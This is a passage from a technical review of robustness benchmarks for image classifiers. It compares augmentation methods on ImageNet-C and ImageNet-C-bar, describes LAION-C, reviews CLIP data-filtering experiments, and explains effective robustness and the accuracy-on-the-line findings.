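Mintun and colleagues next built ImageNet-C-bar, a corruption benchmark designed to be unlike ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that were furthest from ImageNet-C by their feature measure, including sparkles, concentric waves and a checkerboard of blanked-out squares. They fixed this selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed. They also set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had a similar error rate on both benchmarks (57.7% on the new one and 58.1% on ImageNet-C). A smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar is therefore unlikely to be simply because it is harder.

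The table shows how many percentage points each method took off ResNet-50's error.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by a search for clean accuracy) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment (alterations made inside an image-processing network) | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
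| ANT (noise learned to be difficult for the network) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (Gaussian noise in a square patch) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps hardly any. Patch Gaussian trains on one of ImageNet-C's own corruptions, while AugMix trains on a broad mix of alterations, which is more likely to include something close to a new corruption.

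How much of the gain remains also depends on which new corruptions are averaged. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AugMix's gain shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.1, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian do almost no better than the baseline. Mintun and colleagues argue that 15 corruptions are a very small sample of all possible ones, and that researchers should hold back some *types* of corruption for a final test, just as they hold back images.

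### Gains from better networks carry over

Networks that improved mainly by other means did not show the same loss. ResNeXt-101 WSL, which was pre-trained on Instagram pictures, had an error rate 20.0 points lower than the baseline ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and 18.5 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. A small vision transformer improved on the baseline by 13.6 points on ImageNet-C and 16.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

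*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because its networks of different depths share a standard training recipe. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, and mCE fell by 14.3 points on ImageNet-C and 12.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. Nearly all the deeper network's gain on ImageNet-C therefore carried over to the different corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar.

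Noisy Student may be an intermediate case, since it combines extra images with distorted training images. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. This suggests that part of its gain on ImageNet-C came from the distortions used in training. But EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest network in its family, so this single comparison is weak evidence about the far larger EfficientNet-L2.

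Yang and colleagues also tested a new training method on both benchmarks. Early in training, the method keeps the half of the first-layer filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted. It replaces the other half with flipped and shuffled copies of the stable filters, then freezes the layer. On ResNet-50, it lowered mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Adding the method to AugMix improved mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but made it slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar. A likely reason is that the method uses contrast changes and added noise to find the stable filters, and ImageNet-C tests both.

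Some results from the same experiments favour augmentation. When Yang and colleagues used AugMix alone, mCE fell by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so the whole gain carried over. That gain was much smaller than the original 12.2 points, perhaps because they trained for half as long. Mixup, which blends two different training pictures, lowered mCE by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. A modern training recipe that combines several augmentations with much longer training lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 and 13.3 points on the two benchmarks and raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. ImageNet-C alone therefore cannot show whether a gain from augmentation will carry over to other corruptions.

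### LAION-C: a test for models trained on web pictures

Developers choose their augmentations and usually report them, but a model trained on web pictures can learn about corruptions without anyone intending it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found examples from all four groups of corruptions. They argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on this collection.

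They therefore designed LAION-C, a corruption benchmark with six distortions meant to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways, separates the colour channels and overlays horizontal lines.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short, roughly vertical strokes.
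- **Geometric shapes** covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes the cells of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues gave each distortion five intensities, ranging from almost no difficulty to a level at which either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The images come from ImageNet's validation set and are grouped into 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "fruit", which cover 285 of the original classes. Each broad class has 273 images, giving about 131,000 distorted versions in total. Random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

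Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 19 people classified 600 pictures each. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, scores levelled off among the stronger models, while LAION-C scores still varied widely. Li and colleagues also compared nine models pre-trained on a LAION dataset of about two billion images. The standard deviation of their scores was about 27% on LAION-C and averaged about 10% across other out-of-distribution tests.

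The 27% figure probably exaggerates how well LAION-C separates models. Li and colleagues list average LAION-C scores for four LAION-trained models, which range from 36.4% to 57.3% with a standard deviation of only 10 points. The 27% figure seems to also include differences between easy and hard intensities. LAION-C still separates the four models better than ImageNet does, since their clean accuracies are only 3.2 points apart.

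### Models compared with people

To check that the test was possible, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score for that distortion in Li's main results table.

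| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

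The fine-tuned scores are not a fair target for ordinary models, because fine-tuning on the test distortions defeats the purpose of the benchmark. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network learned cues that no person would use. The 30-point gain also shows how much training on a distortion can raise a score.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. EVA-G, the best model overall, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best results from different people. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both are several generations old.

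The lead over people comes almost entirely from three distortions, on which models are ahead by 18 to 41 points. On the other three (mosaics, glitches and vertical lines), the best models and the best people are within 5 points of each other. The large leads do not necessarily mean that models recognise objects better. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models identify some pictures from the background that remains visible. Models and people also tend to fail on different pictures. The agreement between their errors was only about 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

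The high scores on LAION-C are still evidence that recent progress comes from more than familiarity with blur and noise. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% clean accuracy scored 19.9% on LAION-C, while ViT-H, with 88.6% clean accuracy, scored 57.3% before fine-tuning. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, about 83% of pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks (Kendall rank correlation 0.66). There would be little reason to expect this agreement if ImageNet-C scores had improved only because the training data contained corrupted images.

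Training can also resemble LAION-C. The EVA models learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps when shapes or stickers cover an object. BEiT v2 learned in a similar way from ImageNet pictures. Its larger version scored 43.8% on stickers, compared with 24.6% for ViT-H, although its average over all six distortions was lower than ViT-H's. It scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so this training does not help with every kind of covering.

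### Is LAION-C really further from the training data?

Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence besides their search. The first is that models find LAION-C harder than ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar, because familiar distortions can also be hard. A heavily blurred photograph is hard to recognise however many blurred photographs a model has seen. Li and colleagues also picked distortions that gave models trouble and then tuned the intensities until performance fell to chance, so LAION-C would have been hard whether or not its distortions were familiar. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two benchmarks.

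The other evidence is a measured distance. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of images through the features that a network computes from them. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

With features from a CLIP-trained network, the FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like the web as a whole than ImageNet-C is. But FID uses only the average and spread of each set, so it cannot show whether a small share of LAION's 400 million pictures closely resemble the test images. Even a small share would be a very large number of examples, and those may be what matters, as the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur showed. Some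 of each distance must also come from ordinary differences between ImageNet photographs and web pictures rather than from the distortions.

Web training data probably contains fewer images with LAION-C's distortions than with ImageNet-C's, since few people post photographs redrawn in vertical strokes. The size of the difference is unknown.

Tests that use unfamiliar corruptions are less realistic, because cameras often produce blur and noise but almost never produce mosaics of other photographs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that combine vision and language, takes the opposite approach to Li and colleagues and calls for testing everyday corruptions when a model is meant for safety-critical use. A model that handles blur well because it has seen millions of blurred pictures still handles blur well, so its ImageNet-C score is useful to someone who will use the model on blurred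 pictures. But the score is poor evidence of how the model will cope with kinds of damage it wasn't trained on.

Even for familiar corruptions, accuracy can hide changes in a model's behaviour. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about corrupted pictures. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers flipped to right ones, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers became less reliable. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so such flips are probably rarer on an ordinary test.

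### Removing similar pictures from the training data

A more direct test of the effect of familiarity is to remove the familiar pictures from the training data and retrain. Two papers by overlapping teams did this for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a new CLIP model from scratch after removing near-matches to the test images from its training data. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they used CLIP's features to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set was.

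| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and hardly at all on the other two. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that near-matches could not explain CLIP's results, and that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

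But removing near-matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other things in the training data, and those may be enough to teach a model to interpret sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed whole visual styles. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest and kept only the pictures sorted with high confidence, which gave them 57 million natural images. They trained one CLIP model on these images and, for comparison, another on 57 million LAION pictures chosen at random.

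| Training data (57 million pictures) | Average accuracy on natural test sets | Average accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but barely changed accuracy on natural images. Adding the renditions back restored the lost accuracy. After the team removed some pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets, the drop in accuracy on renditions was larger, from 39.6% to 17.8%. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more natural images did not make up for the missing styles.

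The 2023 paper concludes that CLIP can generalise well beyond its training pictures. The 2024 paper attributes much of that apparent ability to renditions in the training data, and finds that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 paper's filtered dataset. The two papers' measurements are compatible, because CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, but only if it has seen many pictures in similar styles. The 2024 experiment is the better test of whether a model can handle a style it has never seen, and it found that models mostly cannot.

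The results in both papers are more favourable to ImageNet-A. Removing its near-matches from the training data lowered CLIP's score by 0.3 points, and removing renditions barely lowered the average score on a group of natural test sets that includes ImageNet-A. CLIP's ImageNet-A score therefore does not depend much on near-copies or drawings. However, unusual photographs like those in ImageNet-A remained in the training data both times and may have helped.

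Neither paper tested ImageNet-C. The equivalent experiment would be to train CLIP on LAION without its noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. That would be hard because most photographs on the web have gone through JPEG compression, which is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

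## How much of a gain is robustness beyond clean accuracy?

Classifiers with higher clean accuracy usually score higher on shifted images too, even if their developers did nothing to make them robust. To test whether a model is unusually robust to a shift, researchers compare its accuracy on the shifted images with the accuracy they would predict from its clean accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

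Taori and colleagues, who found the bend in ImageNet-A scores by testing 204 models, compare two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted images, but they would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points under the shift, while the second loses 14.

The size of the drop is not a good measure by itself, because it changes with clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested lost 10.7, yet both lie close to the same line. Taori and colleagues therefore measure robustness from the line. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the clean accuracy of model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its shifted accuracy. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with clean accuracy $x$, the effective robustness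 of $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

If the shifted test in the example is ImageNetV2, the baseline can be the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. On that line, a standard model with 80% clean accuracy should score 68.6%, and one with 90% should score 79.7%. The effective robustness of the first model in the example is therefore 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points, and the second's is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

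A training method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless, if it lowers clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ trained with the method to the same model $f$ without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful method should make both numbers positive.

Under this definition, a model can improve faster on a shifted test than on the clean test without being more robust. If standard models gain two points of shifted accuracy for every point of clean accuracy, a new model that gains five clean points and ten shifted points has exactly the shifted accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Much of the fast progress on harder tests could be of this kind.

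### How the baseline is fitted

To fit $\beta$, Taori and colleagues used only standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet's usual training set without any special attention to robustness. They converted both accuracies to the logit scale, a close relative of the probit scale, and fitted a straight line,

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,$$

then converted the prediction back to a percentage. When a shifted test covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured clean accuracy on those classes too.

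The fit accounts for practically all the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on single video frames from ImageNet-Vid, and 83% on single frames from YouTube-BB, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. One point of effective robustness therefore means more on ImageNetV2 than on YouTube-BB.

### What 204 models showed

The study covers 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 types of corruption (some of them the same corruption in two file formats) and images computed to fool each model. Taori and colleagues count 78 standard models, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. (The three counts add up to 194, which leaves ten models unexplained.)

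Most of the robustness methods gave no benefit on the natural shifts. Among models with more than ResNet-50's 76% clean accuracy, nearly all those clearly above the ImageNetV2 line had learned from extra data, and even they were not far above it:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 points |
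| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million JFT pictures | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million JFT pictures | −0.2 points |

The last two models used images from the same collection, so a large dataset alone does not guarantee a gain. Noisy Student's gain of 1.1 points means that its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 points the line predicted.

The video tests show why relative robustness matters. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images computed to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the strict version of ImageNet-Vid, where a model must also classify the neighbouring frames correctly. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy fell less from the single frames to the strict version because it started lower.

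Taori and colleagues then asked whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts. For all the models that were not standard ones, they compared the two:

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid, single frames | 0.61 |
| YouTube-BB, single frames | 0.52 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concludes that robustness to synthetic shifts is at most weakly related to robustness to natural ones. That is right for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but it understates the gains on video. Video frames are often blurred or compressed, so corruption training could plausibly help there. One ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness on YouTube-BB. Training on greyscale images, pixelated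 images or images with Gaussian noise also raised both measures there. Training on images with altered colour saturation helped little on video. A model trained this way lost only 1 point when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points on neighbouring video frames, where the ordinary model lost 19.

The correlation of 0.24 for ImageNetV2 is also statistically weak evidence, because almost every model's effective robustness there lies between −1 and 2 points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.9 points either way for a model at 70% accuracy, although some of that error is common to all models and cancels out. When effective robustness varies so little, even a good predictor of it will show a weak correlation. The stronger finding is that hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, including models with 10 or more points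 of it on corrupted images.

### The reply from *The Many Faces of Robustness*

Hendrycks and colleagues replied directly to an early version of the Taori study in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. They aimed to show that methods that help on synthetic corruptions can also help on real pictures. Their main evidence is a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each training picture through an image-processing network and randomly disturbs the network's internal values, which produces a distorted picture of the same object.

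To compare synthetic blur with real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues also searched Flickr for class names plus "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Test | Error, ordinary ResNet-50 | Error with DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, all 1,000 classes | 23.9% | 24.2% |
| Clean images, ImageNet-R's 200 classes | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 53.2% |
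| ImageNet-C, four kinds of blur | 65% | 45% |
| Real blurry pictures | 58.7% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose 10.7 points while clean accuracy hardly changed, so the gain cannot come from a generally better classifier. The training method used only ImageNet pictures and synthetic distortions of them, which shows that synthetic augmentation can help on a natural shift such as ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their study and got nearly the same result. They measured an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a ResNeXt-101 trained the same way. Across all non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it rose to 0.76 when they excluded adversarially trained models and models trained on extra data. DeepAugment gave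 no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The real blurry pictures give weaker support. The gain on them was 7 points, about a third of the gain on synthetic blur, and a score on 1,000 pictures is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures. But the smallest of these gains, 1.8 points from training with speckle noise, could be due to chance.

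Hendrycks and colleagues also report cases where augmentation failed. They trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of North American shopfronts, then tested them on shopfronts in France. The ordinary ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. Error in France was 59.1% with DeepAugment and 55.4% with AugMix. AugMix's improvement was about what one would expect from its slightly better accuracy on North American shopfronts. On a clothing dataset with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, no method did much better than expected from its accuracy on familiar pictures.

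The two teams' measurements agree, and the teams differ mostly in how they summarize them. Augmentation that disturbs texture and fine detail helps with drawings, toys and blur, where texture or detail has changed. It does little for unfamiliar buildings, odd camera angles or the subtle differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which goes too far given the results on French shopfronts. But the correlation of 0.24 is also a poor reason to dismiss ImageNet-C, because a different natural test gives a different result.

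### How general is the straight line?

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models' scores follow a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours. For each pair of tests, they plotted every model on probit axes and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores on the shifted test that a straight line accounts for.

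| Task | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
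| Orientation of rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations, pre-trained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations, other models | 0.536 | 63 |

Models stayed on the same line when Miller and colleagues varied model size, stopped training early or trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 data. More data *of the same kind* moves a model up the line but does not move it above the line.

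The line fit the data badly in two cases. One was deciding whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue from a new hospital, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The other was CIFAR-10 with added Gaussian noise, one of the standard corruptions, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. The same corruptions gave closer linear fits on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

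### Why models might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Imagine just two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let each picture be a point with $d$ coordinates. The points of each class are spread equally in all directions around a centre, at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier projects a point onto a direction $\theta$ and looks at the sign, so its accuracy is

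$$\mathrm{acc}_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

Now let the shift move the centre to $a\mu+b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to $c\sigma$. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

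The first term is a straight line on probit axes and is the same for every classifier. Only the second term depends on the individual classifier, and it is close to zero because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Its last factor is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is less than 0.003 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Real photographs don't form two round clouds of points, but the model makes useful predictions about when the line should break. It should break if someone chooses $\Delta$ with knowledge of the classifiers, roughly as adversarial selection does. Models can rise above the line if their pre-training data contain information about $\Delta$. The line should also break if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary Gaussian noise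 is equally strong in all directions, but natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers added noise that varied in the same pattern as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that misleading cues in the training data, combined with wrong labels, can make accuracy on clean and shifted data move in opposite directions.

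### CLIP: higher shifted accuracy at the same clean accuracy

The clearest case of a model far above the line is CLIP. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and then used it zero-shot on ImageNet. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and picking the best match.

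Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model has 76.2% clean accuracy, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. It scored 77.2% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-101 scored 4.7% in the tests that accompanied ImageNet-A's release. Across seven natural shifts, they found that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between clean and shifted accuracy.

ImageNet-A makes the gain look larger than it is. The model used to select its pictures is closely related to ResNet-101, so CLIP has the advantage that any very different model would have. ImageNetV2 doesn't have this bias. CLIP scored 70.1% on it, while the line from Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% for a model with CLIP's clean accuracy. The difference, an effective robustness of 5.7 points, is far less than 72 points but more than twice the highest figure in the table of models trained on extra data.

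CLIP was not robust to everything. It scored 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, scored 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures resembling MNIST's digits. They take this as a sign that CLIP does little to fix the underlying weakness of neural networks on unfamiliar data, and instead avoids it by training on so much data that few things are unfamiliar.

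### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

- the number of training pictures
- the kinds of pictures
- captions as the training signal
- the use of text to name the classes at test time
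- the contrastive training objective, which rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption and not with others

The number of training images was the easiest explanation to rule out, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but keeps the model on the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on the robustness tests.

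To separate the effect of captions from the effect of pictures, Fang and colleagues needed a dataset with both captions and class labels. They recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had originally written for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures and captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained models followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from language had not made them more robust.

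Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then gave a picture a class label whenever its caption contained the name of an ImageNet class, and finished the training as ordinary classification. They used no language model, yet the results were similar to those of CLIP training on the same data. They also found no sign that the contrastive objective or the text used at test time mattered much.

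Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training pictures is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps only indirectly. Captions let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without sorting them into classes.

The ImageNet experiment used so few pictures that its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% clean accuracy, and captions might start to help at the much higher accuracies that CLIP reaches. But the conclusion fits the finding that removing drawings and other renditions from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on renditions by almost half. It also fits the geometric model, in which varied pre-training data can carry information that ImageNet lacks about a shift.

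### What happens when CLIP learns ImageNet?

Training CLIP further on ImageNet might combine its robustness with higher clean accuracy. Radford and colleagues tried a mild version of this by leaving CLIP's network unchanged and training only a linear classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's training images.

| Test | Zero-shot | With a classifier trained on ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
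| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet (with ImageNet's class names) | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points, which Radford and colleagues equate with about three years of progress at the time, but accuracy under shift did not improve on average. The only natural test with a clear improvement was ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet. Even there, CLIP's effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3, measured against the line used above.

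The model scored 5.8 points higher on ImageNetV2 than before, but its effective robustness fell because the baseline rose by more than 10 points. On ImageNet-R, the model's accuracy itself fell. The exact effective robustness figures depend on the baseline. A clean accuracy of 85.4% is higher than that of any model Recht and colleagues used for their line, so the line has to be extended. A line drawn on probit axes through their weakest and strongest models would put the remaining effective robustness at 0.5 points.

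Radford and colleagues also trained the classifier on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 examples per class. Effective robustness fell gradually as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on clean images but was less robust. Fang and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found the same gradual loss while fine-tuning whole networks.

Fine-tuning does not always erase the benefit of pre-training. On the camera-trap photographs, Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures, fine-tuned models were more accurate but returned to the line for models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest, though they had not tested it, that pre-training on ImageNet makes a network more robust to varied camera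 angles. This would help with wildlife cameras in new places but not with satellite pictures, which are always taken from directly above.

### Is one baseline fair to every model?

The ImageNet validation set resembles the training data of a model trained on ImageNet, but for zero-shot CLIP it is already a shifted test, with its own style of photograph and labelling habits. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) therefore argues that a single baseline is unfair when models have learned from different data. CLIP's clean accuracy understates its general ability, so the baseline predicts too low a shifted score and CLIP's effective robustness comes out too high. Training only a linear classifier on top of the same network raised CLIP's clean accuracy to 85.4%, which supports this argument.

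Their repair is to predict shifted accuracy from several familiar tests at once, with one for each source of training data. For a comparison of ImageNet models with models trained on LAION's web pictures, the baseline would take the form

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta=w_1\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})+w_2\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{LAION}})+b.$$

When the baseline accounts for accuracy on web pictures, a model that does well on them needs a higher score on shifted test sets to count as robust. This reduces the advantage of CLIP-like models.

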